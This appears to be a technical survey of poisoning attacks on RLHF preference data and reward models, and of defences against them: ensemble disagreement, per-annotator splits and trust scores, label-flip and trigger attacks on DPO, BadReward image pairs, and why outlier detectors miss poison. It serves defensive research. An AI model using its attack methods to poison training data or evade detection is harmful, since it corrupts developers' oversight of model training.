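If V is the variance of the error all members share and W is the variance of each member's independent error, the mean score of k members has error variance V + W/k. Disagreement is the variance of the scores across members. With five models and V = W = 1, the error variance is 1.2 and disagreement is 0.8. If V rises to 4, the error variance rises to 4.2 but disagreement stays at 0.8. Adding members reduces W/k but not V.

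If every member of an ensemble overrates lists by one point, the scores are identical to those of an ensemble that correctly rates lists in a world where they deserve the extra point. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the members' scores alone can distinguish the two situations. To tell them apart, a developer needs outside evidence of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

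The same reasoning shows when disagreement can reveal poisoning. Suppose the members would otherwise agree, but a fraction f of them has learned to add δ points to the attacker's preferred response. The mean score rises by fδ, and the standard deviation across members is δ√(f(1 − f)). With one poisoned model out of 20, the mean rises by 0.05δ and the standard deviation is 0.22δ, so the sign of poisoning is larger than its effect on the mean. With ten poisoned models, both are 0.5δ. With all 20 poisoned, the mean rises by the full δ, but the standard deviation is zero, so disagreement doesn't reveal the poisoning.

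The members of a seed ensemble all train on the same preference data, so f is likely to be close to one even for ensembles whose members differ in pretraining seed, which did best against reward hacking. An ensemble can therefore cancel accidental errors well and still be useless for detecting poisoned data.

### What separate data leaves in common

Disjoint splits keep f low if only a few of them contain poisoned data, but they do not make the models independent. The splits usually all contain responses to the same kinds of prompt, labelled by annotators who followed the same instructions. If those annotators slightly favour long answers, every split will contain that preference. Bias in the model that wrote the responses can also appear in every split.

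The members usually also share a pretrained base, whose influence persists through reward training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom".

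The team then trained its own reward models on two preference datasets with no overlap. Changing the dataset had little effect on the gap between Gemma and Llama. Adding data narrowed the gap, but this took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then both still differed from models built on Alibaba's Qwen. The splits in the 20-model experiment held about 8,000 pairs each. Reward models trained from one base on splits that small would probably keep most of the base's leanings, and they would all keep the same ones.

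In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained each ensemble member on a random resample of the preference data, with a different starting point for its final layer. The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all had started from one pretrained model.

In designs that use less compute, ensemble members share even more. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the common practice of attaching several small scoring networks, or heads, to one pretrained model. If that model represents two responses identically, each head must give both the same score. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) assigns each training example to a random head, which resembles splitting the data. But the heads share a base model, and training begins with an ordinary one-head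 reward model, so poisoned data present at that stage could affect every head.

Building the ensemble members on different base models would remove some shared errors, but it would also add many disagreements unrelated to poisoning. A Gemma model and a Llama model, for example, would disagree about "Love" and "Freedom" even without an attacker, and a detector would have to separate such disagreements from those caused by poisoning.

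### Penalizing disputed responses

Most work on ensembles uses disagreement to adjust the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious rules. One takes the lowest score in the ensemble. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean score − c × variance of the scores

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules belong to one family:

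reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

A very large β gives the plain mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44, so if the reward is the mean minus c times the variance, c = 0.5 gives 0.68. Suppose all ten models score a second response at 1. The first response has the higher mean, so training on the mean alone makes it more common. With the penalty, the second response gets the higher reward, and the policy moves towards responses on which the models agree. A penalty that is too strong can push the reward below every member's score. With c = 2, the first response gets −1.48.

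Coste and colleagues got encouraging results with five-member ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, and in one version they mislabelled a random quarter of the pairs. When the policy picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, both cautious rules prevented the decline in true quality, but the plain mean did not on the noisy data. In reinforcement learning, the rules also needed a KL penalty, but only a twentieth of what a single reward model required.

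However, random mislabelling is an easier problem than poisoning. Random flips follow no consistent rule, so members trained from different seeds can fit them differently, and their errors partly cancel. Poisoned pairs all push the reward in the same direction, so members trained on them would tend to learn the same error.

A penalty also does not identify which models are wrong. In the example with ten models, the eight high scores might come from models poisoned to favour a brand, and the two low scores from clean models. The penalty then works against the attacker. But the two low scores might instead come from models poisoned to suppress mentions of a competitor, and then the penalty helps the attacker. Or all ten models might be clean, with two trained on data from people with unusual tastes. The reward is 0.68 in all three cases. Taking the lowest score can help an attacker even more,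 because one poisoned model can then block any response by scoring it low.

To detect poisoning, a developer must also trace disputed responses back to the dissenting models and the data they trained on. The penalty applies to responses the policy writes during training and does not remove the poisoned pairs from the data. If the penalty works, the policy stops producing the disputed responses, so the evidence becomes scarcer as training continues. The developer should therefore record each member's scores before combining them. Small ensembles make the investigation harder because a variance estimated from five members is typically off by about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues.

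The disagreement penalty is zero where all the ensemble members make the same error. Because it lowers the reward for outputs the members disagree on, it may even leave shared errors as the most effective way to get a high reward.

### Do larger and more varied panels help?

Research from 2026 has mostly confirmed the pattern that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy that the members' average bias would produce. Adding members removes their individual errors but not the error they share. They offer this as an explanation for the earlier results but ran no ensemble experiments.

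Drawing models from different companies might seem to solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

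where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, so a developer who trusted unanimity would have accepted a wrong answer in every eleventh case. The judges were general language models that answered prompts, not reward models trained on preferences, but a test on preference pairs also gave about two effective votes.

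Optimization makes shared errors more harmful because it steers the policy toward cases where the judges are wrong together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), four language models from different families, including the policy itself, judged whether the policy's answers to school maths problems were correct, and the policy trained on their average verdict. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had found formulaic ways of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even when the answer was wrong.

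Ensembles still have some value. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of five judges on maths problems, using each to choose among 32 answers. The full panel selected slightly better answers than single judges did and overrated them less. None of the more elaborate weightings selected better answers than the plain mean. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, which limits what the comparison can show. None of these 2026 experiments included poisoned data either.

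Outside evidence helped more than extra judges. In a separate run in which the policy was its own judge, Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer on 1% of the problems, and this largely prevented the collapse. However, maths problems have correct answers to show, and open-ended prompts may not. Afrin and Shihab compared two independent judges as possible outside standards and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an attacker promoting a brand or an opinion would be most likely to operate.

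## Splitting feedback by source and letting reward models screen each other

Random splits confine a handful of poisoned comparisons to a few reward models, but a larger number will reach them all. If the developer knows who supplied each comparison, splitting the data by contributor can keep the poisoned comparisons in one group. Other defences train on all the data together and estimate how much to trust each comparison or contributor.

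### One bad annotator in a hundred

Suppose a hundred annotators each label 1,000 comparisons, and 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are poisoned to promote a brand. The developer trains ten reward models on 10,000 comparisons each. If the developer splits the comparisons randomly, each model gets about 100 poisoned ones, so all ten learn the same bias toward the brand. But if one annotator supplied all the poison and the developer keeps each annotator's work together, one split is 10% poison and the other nine are clean.

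Suppose the honest data includes 500 comparisons between a neutral answer and one that promotes the brand, and honest annotators choose the neutral answer 90% of the time. The table shows the margin by which each model would score the neutral answer higher if it fit the labels as closely as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| | Random splits | Splits by annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | About 100 in every split | 1,000 in one split, none in nine |
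| Margin for the neutral answer | About −0.8 in all ten models | About −3.1 in one model, 2.2 in nine |
| Votes for the neutral answer | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean margin | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation of the margins | About 0.2, from chance | About 1.6 |

If the developer splits the feedback at random, the attacker wins every vote and the models hardly disagree. Splitting by annotator instead makes the attacker lose nine to one, and the dissenting model narrows the search to ten people. The developer could then retrain that model ten times, leaving out one annotator each time, to see whose feedback causes the dissent.

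Splitting by source also makes the voting certificate more useful. If a fixed rule assigns each annotator to one split, a corrupt annotator can change only one model's vote, however many pairs they submit. A unanimous vote of ten models then withstands four corrupt annotators, whereas with random splits it is only certain to withstand four poisoned pairs.

Splitting feedback by source depends on the poison coming from few sources, and an attacker with many accounts can spread it across every split. It also requires records of who labelled what, which a downloaded dataset may lack. Because annotators differ in taste and often specialize in certain subjects or languages, splitting by annotator causes more disagreement between the reward models even on clean data. One remedy is to regroup the annotators several times and retrain the models. If the model that disagrees with the others on a subject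 is always the one trained on a particular annotator's labels, those labels are the likely cause.

### Two reward models that choose each other's data

A developer without such records has to judge the comparisons directly. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) propose Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM) for this in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They first trained a reward model on the helpful-harmless data for several passes and recorded how well it fitted each pair. Most pairs had a low, steady loss. For some, the loss stayed high because the model kept preferring the response labelled worse. For others, the loss swung from pass to pass and the model's predictions were near chance. A reward model trained on a smaller set of well-fitted pairs produced a better policy than one trained on the full dataset.

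A single model could discard the pairs it fits badly, but it would tend to confirm its own early mistakes. CRM therefore trains two reward models side by side:

1. Before each pass through the data, sort the pairs by reward margin, from largest to smallest, so that the models meet easy comparisons before difficult ones.
2. For each pair in a batch, have both models compute the Bradley-Terry probability of the labelled winner.
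3. Let each model select the pairs to which it gives the highest probabilities. If the developer estimates that 40% of the labels are wrong, each model keeps 60% of the batch, or about 38 pairs out of 64.
4. Train each model on the pairs that the other one selected.

The sorting in the first step is the curriculum, which is meant to keep the two models at a similar level so that neither becomes too weak to review data for the other. In the team's tests, accuracy fell when they removed the curriculum, and also when they let each model review its own data.

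Zhang, Jing and colleagues created the noise by flipping each training label with a probability of 20% or 40%. They built the reward models on Llama-3.2-3B. The largest gain they highlight is 9.94 percentage points, which comes from training on the helpful-harmless data with 40% of the labels flipped and testing on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

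| RewardBench accuracy, 40% of labels flipped | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 81.4% | 44.1% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| CRM | 85.2% | 34.9% | 68.9% | 86.2% | 74.4% |

Most of the gain came from reasoning, while accuracy fell on safety and difficult chat. The overall score weights the categories unequally, and a plain average of the four rises only from 67.3% to 68.8%. On the helpful-harmless dataset's own test questions, CRM gained 1.1 points. With half as many flipped labels, it gained 10.4 points on RewardBench, so the gain did not grow with the noise.

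A second dataset gives clearer evidence that CRM helps when labels are flipped. Skywork-Reward contains 80,000 carefully selected pairs, and on its original labels CRM improved RewardBench accuracy only slightly, from 83.9% to 86.2%. With 40% of the labels flipped, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 60.6%, while CRM reached 69.4%, recovering a little over a third of the lost accuracy.

### Why chosen poison is harder to filter

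Zhang, Jing and colleagues mention malicious attacks as a possible cause of noisy labels, but they added noise only by flipping labels at random. Even with 40% of labels flipped, most labels in every large group of similar pairs remain correct, so the reward model still learns the honest preference and fits the flipped pairs badly.

In the brand example, poisoned pairs outnumber clean ones by two to one among the pairs about the brand. Both CRM models receive all the data, so both would probably learn to favour the brand, give the poisoned pairs high probabilities and pass them to each other. The filter might then discard the clean pairs that contradict the poison and strengthen the attack.

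CRM would also be a poor way to detect rare poison, because it discards a fixed share of the data. It worked well when each model kept between 70% and 90% of the pairs. If each model kept 80%, CRM would discard 20,000 of the 100,000 comparisons in the example. Even if these included all 1,000 poisoned pairs, only 5% of the discarded pairs would be poisoned. That may be acceptable for cleaning a large dataset, but it would not help an investigator much.

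*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats corrupted labels as sparse outliers, rare exceptions to the pattern in the rest of the data. This assumption fits careless mistakes and misunderstandings, but not a thousand preference pairs that all promote the same brand.

### Scoring the contributors

A label that looks only slightly odd on its own may be more suspicious if the same person supplied hundreds like it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability η for each annotator, which is the probability that a label from that person is correct. If the current model gives the labelled winner a probability p, the confidence in the label is:

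w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model disagrees with a label, giving the annotator's preferred option a probability of only 0.3. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the confidence in the label is 0.79, and training still follows it. If the reliability is 0.6, the confidence drops to 0.39, and training leans towards the opposite preference. The annotator's reliability is then updated to the average confidence in all their labels, and the two calculations repeat as the policy trains.

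RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, by up to seven percentage points. Cao and colleagues also prove that, under idealized training, its estimates of each annotator's reliability converge on the true values if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. Successful poisoning breaks that condition, because RE-PO then measures annotators against the attacker's preferences.

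TriTrust-PBRL goes further and lets trust become negative. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train one reward model together with a trust value α for each expert:

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αm))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward margin m multiplied by the expert's trust α. If the margin is 2, an expert with a trust of 1 prefers A 88% of the time. At a trust of 0 the expert is guessing, and at −1 the expert prefers A only 12% of the time. An expert who reliably picks the worse option is still useful, because the method can reverse their answers.

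The labels alone can't show which side is wrong, because they fit equally well if the sign of every reward and every trust value is reversed. TriTrust-PBRL follows the majority. It starts with all rewards at zero and all experts equally trusted, so the first updates follow the larger group, and trust then shifts towards the experts who agree with the result. In a synthetic test, the method found the correct reward direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one, but never with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones.

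The larger experiments used simulated robots and four simulated experts, with no language models. In a robot-arm task called Sweep-Into, one expert reversed every answer. TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%. RIME, a method that filters suspicious comparisons, reached about half that, and a standard method that treated all experts as reliable stayed near zero. When the unreliable expert answered at random instead, every method learned and the gap narrowed. Resistance to random noise therefore did not carry over to hostile feedback, although RIME was not designed for an expert who reverses every answer.

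Attackers don't need to lie all the time. In another synthetic test, Hosseini and colleagues made the adversarial expert reverse only some answers, chosen at random. Its trust settled near zero when it reversed half and ended slightly positive when it reversed a quarter. An annotator who answers honestly except when a particular brand comes up would probably keep a higher score, because both methods give each person a single score for all subjects. In RE-PO, 50 poisoned labels out of 1,000 can lower the average confidence by at most 0.05.

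The annotator in the brand example poisons every pair they label but might still escape detection, because they supply two-thirds of the comparisons that mention the brand despite being only one of a hundred contributors. TriTrust-PBRL's first updates weight every comparison equally, so on this brand they would move the reward model toward the attacker's labels, and the attacker's trust score might then rise. Splitting the feedback by source among ten separate models limits the same person to one vote.

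### Finding someone to trust

A developer can avoid depending on the majority by starting from contributors known to be honest. *COBRA*, a system by Haider and colleagues (2025), separates feedback into trusted and suspicious cohorts and weights it by consistency before training. It gives trusted contributors more influence when their feedback converges, and relies on the cohort with the lower variance when feedback becomes unstable.

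The project's demonstration page reports 73% accuracy with COBRA under corrupted feedback and 48% without it. It also reports a 30% improvement on conversational tasks. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. The page does not name the task behind the accuracy figures or describe how the feedback was corrupted, so the figures are weak evidence that COBRA can resist feedback deliberately poisoned by an attacker.

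Consistency is an unreliable sign of honesty. Suppose four honest users rate an answer 3, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, while four attackers all give it 9. The attackers' ratings vary less, so a rule that favors the more consistent group would favor the attackers unless the developer had another reason to distrust them.

The trusted cohort therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as staff or carefully vetted annotators. Their labels are expensive, and they may share tastes that most users do not. An account's good record does not guarantee that its feedback is trustworthy either, because attackers may take over the accounts of legitimate users, as Wu and colleagues point out.

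Spot checks against trusted labels can also miss poisoning. Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 60% to 70%, so if a developer checks 20 of an honest annotator's labels, six to eight may differ from the trusted ones. Someone who poisoned 5% of their labels would add about one more, which is too few to notice. Checks work much better when they focus on the poisoned subject. If all 20 labels concerned the brand, the bad annotator in the example would contradict nearly every trusted label. A developer with a small budget for trusted labels could therefore spend it on the comparisons where models trained on different sources disagree most.

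### When the dissenters are honest

All of these methods can flag an honest minority as an attacker. Suppose the ten annotators in one split come from a country where the brand is well known, and they sincerely prefer answers that mention it. The reward model trained on their feedback would also score those answers higher and be outvoted nine to one, just like the poisoned model. This could easily happen if the developer split the data by vendor and each vendor hired in a different country.

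The harm to a flagged group depends on whether its labels are ignored, which removes its influence, or reversed, which counts its preferences against it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversal could override valid minority views, and that negative trust only makes sense when everyone shares the same underlying goal. Other methods favour the majority by design. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) infer a hidden "true" preference from conflicting labels, including on controversial topics, and give more weight to labels that annotators agree on.

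Filtering also hides disagreement. If 10% of annotators prefer the other answer, a reward model trained on everyone's labels gives the majority's choice a probability of 90%. Without the minority's labels, the data looks unanimous and training pushes that probability towards 100%. Before removing anything, a developer could show the disputed pairs to other people from the same country. A sincere local preference should reappear among them, but one planted by a single attacker should not.

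Some contributors fall between the two groups because they hold sincere preferences but exaggerate them to gain influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under one existing method, a single labeller who does this can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeller strongly disagrees with everyone else and overstates a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

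Their alternative estimates a separate reward function for each labeller and combines them with a median. In the brand example, if the poisoned model's margin went from −3.1 to −300, the mean of the ten margins would fall from 1.7 to −28, but the median would stay at 2.2. However, the strength of an honest minority's preferences would have just as little effect on the median.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, in which no labeller can ever gain by misreporting. With k labellers, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit to them. The proof draws on a classic result in voting theory, that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. The median method avoids this limit by making further assumptions about the available policies and by leaving labellers a small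 incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each of them supplies more comparisons.

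## Label flips and crafted pairs that statistical detectors miss

Three research groups have tried standard statistical detectors on preference data that an attacker poisoned with a goal in mind, and no detector stopped the attacks reliably. A developer can use these detectors without knowing who supplied each comparison. They train one model, score every training example by how unusual it is under that model, and flag the highest scores. Researchers built many of them for image classifiers, where a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" is plainly wrong.

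### Ninety labels in thirty thousand

Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who wants to promote or demote one target response. To promote it, the attacker finds comparisons in which the losing response resembles the target and flips those labels. For their language-model test, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of about 30,000 comparisons labelled by which answer is less harmful. To make the task hard, they promoted the response that a clean reward model scored lowest in the dataset.

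Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for the best attacks to make the target outscore every other response or, for demotion, score below every other response. Accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the attack. The flipped labels also affected the policy. It chose a randomly picked target response less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. The team ran the language-model experiments only once because of their cost, so the variation between runs is unknown.

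The 0.3% figure does not apply to preference data in general. Wu and colleagues attribute it to repetition in the dataset. The same prompts and responses recur in many comparisons, so a target has many near-copies, and every flip among them pushes its score the same way. Promotion was much harder elsewhere. On two of three simulated robots, flipping 10% of the labels succeeded only just over 50% of the time. In a product recommendation task, reaching 100% success required flipping 5% of the labels.

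The number of annotators also matters. Wu and colleagues point out that 70 people labelled the collection their data came from. If the annotators shared the work evenly, each supplied 1.4% of the labels, nearly five times the 0.3% the attack needed, although a lone attacker would still have to receive the right comparisons. The team recommends using more annotators and taking a majority vote on each comparison. If four of the 70 were dishonest, they would hold a majority on about 0.7% of the data with three votes per comparison, which is still more than the attack needed, and on about 0.07% with five. In practice, the dishonest annotators could decide somewhat more of the data, because honest annotators often disagree and a single dishonest vote can then decide the result.

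### Four defences against flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tried four defences that other researchers had developed for classification.

| Defence | How it works | Safety task, 0.3% of labels flipped | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral outlier removal | Turns each pair into a vector and removes the pairs furthest along the main direction of variation | Attack success stayed near 100% | Little effect in most tests |
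| Meta-Sift | Trains and evaluates models repeatedly to separate anomalous examples from clean ones | Not run, because of its cost | Not consistently effective |
| Loss outlier removal | Trains a reward model, removes the pairs it fits worst and retrains | Attack success stayed near 100% | Little effect on simulated robots or recommendations, some on Atari games |
| ALIBI | Adds random noise to the labels and corrects for it statistically, which limits the influence of any one label | Attack success stayed near 100% | Usually the best of the four, but inconsistent |

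ALIBI did best on product recommendations. With a tenth of the labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. It probably failed on the safety data because it weakens labels one at a time, while 90 flips among near-identical comparisons have a combined effect.

Spectral removal had little signal to detect on text. The team joined the vectors for the two responses, always putting the winner first, so a flipped pair contained the same two ordinary responses in the opposite order. Loss outlier removal had a large advantage because the team set the number of pairs to remove at one and a half times the number of flips, which a real developer would not know. On the safety data, this meant removing about 135 pairs, and honest labeling mistakes and unusual opinions could easily account for all of them.

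### Poison selected for DPO

An attacker can use DPO's implicit scores to choose which pairs to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, trained a policy on clean data and ranked the pairs by the gap between its scores for the two responses. They then added a trigger to the prompts at the top of the ranking and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They wanted a policy trained on this data to give harmful answers on any subject when the trigger appears.

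The experiments used the harmlessness part of the helpful-harmless dataset, which has 42,537 pairs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers from 1 to 5. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs at random, about 212, gave Llama 2 7B an average rating of 2.26 after five passes through the data. Poisoning the same number from the top of the ranking gave 3.42, about the same as poisoning 4% at random (3.43). But the highest-ranked pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, so an attacker would need to know roughly which model the developer planned to train.

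Without a trigger, even the selected poison had to make up about 25% of the data. Wu and colleagues needed far less because they were changing the score of one response rather than the model's behaviour on every subject.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested four ways of finding the poison, using models trained on data with a poison rate of 5%:

- Spectral analysis of the model's last layer did not separate poisoned pairs from clean ones.
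- Grouping pairs by their gradients (the adjustments that each pair makes to the model in training) gave a few mostly poisoned groups, but these contained only one to five pairs each.
- Removing the tenth of the pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, however the attacker had selected it.
- Removing low-loss pairs caught about 60% of the poison selected by score, but it missed most of the poison selected at random or by gradient.

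The low-loss filter was the only real success, and a modest one. If it also removed a tenth of the data, it discarded about 4,250 pairs, about 1,280 of them poisoned. About 850 poisoned pairs would remain, four times as many as the attack on Llama 2 needed. The developer would also have to know to remove the pairs the model fits best, which is the opposite of the usual advice.

### Cheaper flips and a defence that doesn't look for them

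*SAFER* (2025), a study of how reward models represent safety, notes that most work on poisoned preferences demonstrates the vulnerability and little explores detection. The same is true of several later papers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get a similar effect by flipping fewer labels. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of n fixed features, the labels affect training only through n totals, one for each feature. When there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips produce the same totals, and an attacker can pick the smallest set.

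An existing attack flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. A method that starts from this attack and reduces the number of flips needed 20% to 30% fewer on the full helpful-harmless dataset, depending on the model, and 8% to 13% fewer on a smaller safety dataset. The theory behind the method assumes fixed features, but these tests trained whole models, and the effect sometimes weakened. On the helpful-harmless data, the smallest model's answers were 55% longer than normal under the original attack and 27% longer with fewer flips. The theory also implies that developers have no single set of suspicious labels to search for, because different sets can have the same effect.

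*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* helps explain why repetitive data is so easy to poison. In a simplified form of DPO, flipping a label changes the training gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker needs a few of these vectors to add up to the right push. With K flips, the push can be no larger than:

B × √(K + μK(K − 1))

Here B is the length of the longest vector and μ is the greatest similarity between any two of them, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. The push from 90 flips is at most 9.5B if μ is 0 and 90B if μ is 1. If the attacker's goal requires a larger push than the formula allows, no choice of K flips can achieve it. The experiments on real preference data were very small, with at most 401 comparisons.

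The same researchers then used this result for a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The defence ranks pairs by the length of the vector that a flip would add, without trying to identify which labels were flipped. This length is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label. The developer chooses an upper limit K on the number of flips and removes or down-weights the K top-ranked pairs.

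Removing the pairs with the longest vectors discards some honest data but can still be worthwhile. If the model already gives a correct label a probability of 90%, removing that pair changes the training update by a tenth as much as flipping its label would. The method works best when the attacker concentrates on the highest-ranked pairs. An attacker can still flip K of the remaining pairs, so removing the longest few gives little protection if all the vectors have similar lengths. Yang and colleagues prove their guarantees for the simplified form of DPO and have run only preliminary tests on small models outside it.

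### Image pairs with honest labels

An attacker can poison a reward model without any dishonest labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on image generators in which the attacker submits pairs of images and honest annotators choose between them. One image matches the prompt well and looks normal, but the attacker has altered it slightly so that the image encoder, the part of the reward model that turns pictures into numbers, represents it much like a picture of a different concept. The other image is visibly worse, so annotators pick the altered one, and the reward model learns to favour that concept.

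The attacker's six goals included images of strawberries whenever a prompt mentions fruit and images of bald men whenever it mentions a CEO. The attacker must know which encoder the developer uses, but many reward models rely on public encoders. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of a dataset of about 45,000 human comparisons. Before poisoning, the reward models preferred the image with the attacker's concept in 8% to 56% of test pairs, depending on the concept and the model. Afterwards, they preferred it in 88% to 100% of pairs.

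On prompts containing the trigger, the concept appeared in 41% to 97% of images from the poisoned image generators, compared with at most 27% from clean models. The exception was the goal of drawing cats in an anime style, which failed on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Duan and colleagues suggest that this generator draws such cats too rarely for the reward to reinforce them. On ordinary prompts, scores for image quality and for how well images matched their prompts changed by less than 1%.

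Human inspection did not help. In a blind study of 120 altered pairs, with three annotators per pair, annotators preferred the altered image in 92% of pairs and flagged only one as anomalous. Duan and colleagues describe this evidence as limited because the study was small.

### Six detectors

Duan and colleagues also tested six statistical detectors. Four use the encoder's representation of the images, either of the preferred image alone or of the difference between the two. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an item lies from the average, allowing for how much the data normally varies in each direction. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats items that are separated after few splits as unusual. The other two detectors use a reward model, and flag pairs in which the preferred image has a low score, or scores only slightly above the other image or below it. They set each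 detector's threshold on held-out clean pairs.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, preferred image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation forest, preferred image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, difference between images | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, difference between images | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
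| Reward model, low score for preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward model, low reward margin | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Flagging pairs at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 and detection rates of 1% and 5%. Both isolation forests did worse, which means the poisoned pairs looked more typical than the clean ones. Mahalanobis distance on the preferred image did best, but this result may overstate how well it detects poisoning. The poisoned and clean images came from different generators, and Duan and colleagues warn that the detector may partly have picked up on that difference.

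The two reward-based detectors show how misleading AUROC can be. The margin-based detector has the higher AUROC, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught less poison than random flagging would have. AUROC also counts thresholds at which a detector flags half the clean data. A developer can use only the strictest thresholds, where these detectors found almost no poison.

### What a flag is worth

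Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 pairs, of which 3,000 are poisoned, and the developer uses the reward-score detector at a 5% false positive rate. It flags 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, or 258, and 5% of the 97,000 clean pairs, or 4,850. About 5% of the 5,108 flagged pairs are therefore poisoned, compared with 3% of pairs picked at random.

Deleting every flagged pair would leave 2,742 poisoned pairs among 94,892. The poison rate would fall from 3% to 2.9%, still well above the 2% that was enough in the experiments. Reviewing the flagged pairs by hand would not help much either. If the developer's reviewers noticed altered images as rarely as the annotators in the blind study, they would recognize about two of the 258 poisoned pairs that were flagged.

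The Mahalanobis detector would do better, with 714 of its 5,564 flags (13%) correct. Tightening its false positive rate to 1% would raise precision to about 17% but leave 2,808 of the 3,000 poisoned pairs in place. Precision would be much lower if poison were rarer. If only 300 of the 100,000 pairs were poisoned, the same share as in the attack by Wu and colleagues, the reward-score detector would flag about 26 of them along with nearly 5,000 clean pairs.

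### Why the poison looks ordinary

An outlier detector can catch poisoned data only if it measures something that differs between poisoned and clean data. In image classification, the mismatch between picture and label is often such a difference, but a flipped preference label may just look like an unusual opinion. In BadReward the label is correct, so having more people check it would confirm it.

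Inspecting the content of the poisoned data doesn't help much either. The label-flipping attackers used responses that were already in the dataset, and Duan and colleagues used images that fit their prompts. Content filters also do little when the attacker's goal is harmless in itself. Neither of the two filters tested made much difference to five of the six goals, which involved harmless things such as strawberries and spectacles. The sixth goal was to add blood to pictures of traffic accidents. For that goal, a filter for inappropriate images reduced the share that were bloody and got through from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three-quarters of all the images.

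Another problem with loss-based detectors is that the model used to compute the loss has usually been trained on the poisoned data. In the earlier brand example, a reward model that fits all the data closely has a loss of 0.36 on a poisoned label and 1.20 on an honest label against the brand, so a filter that removes high-loss pairs would remove honest pairs first.

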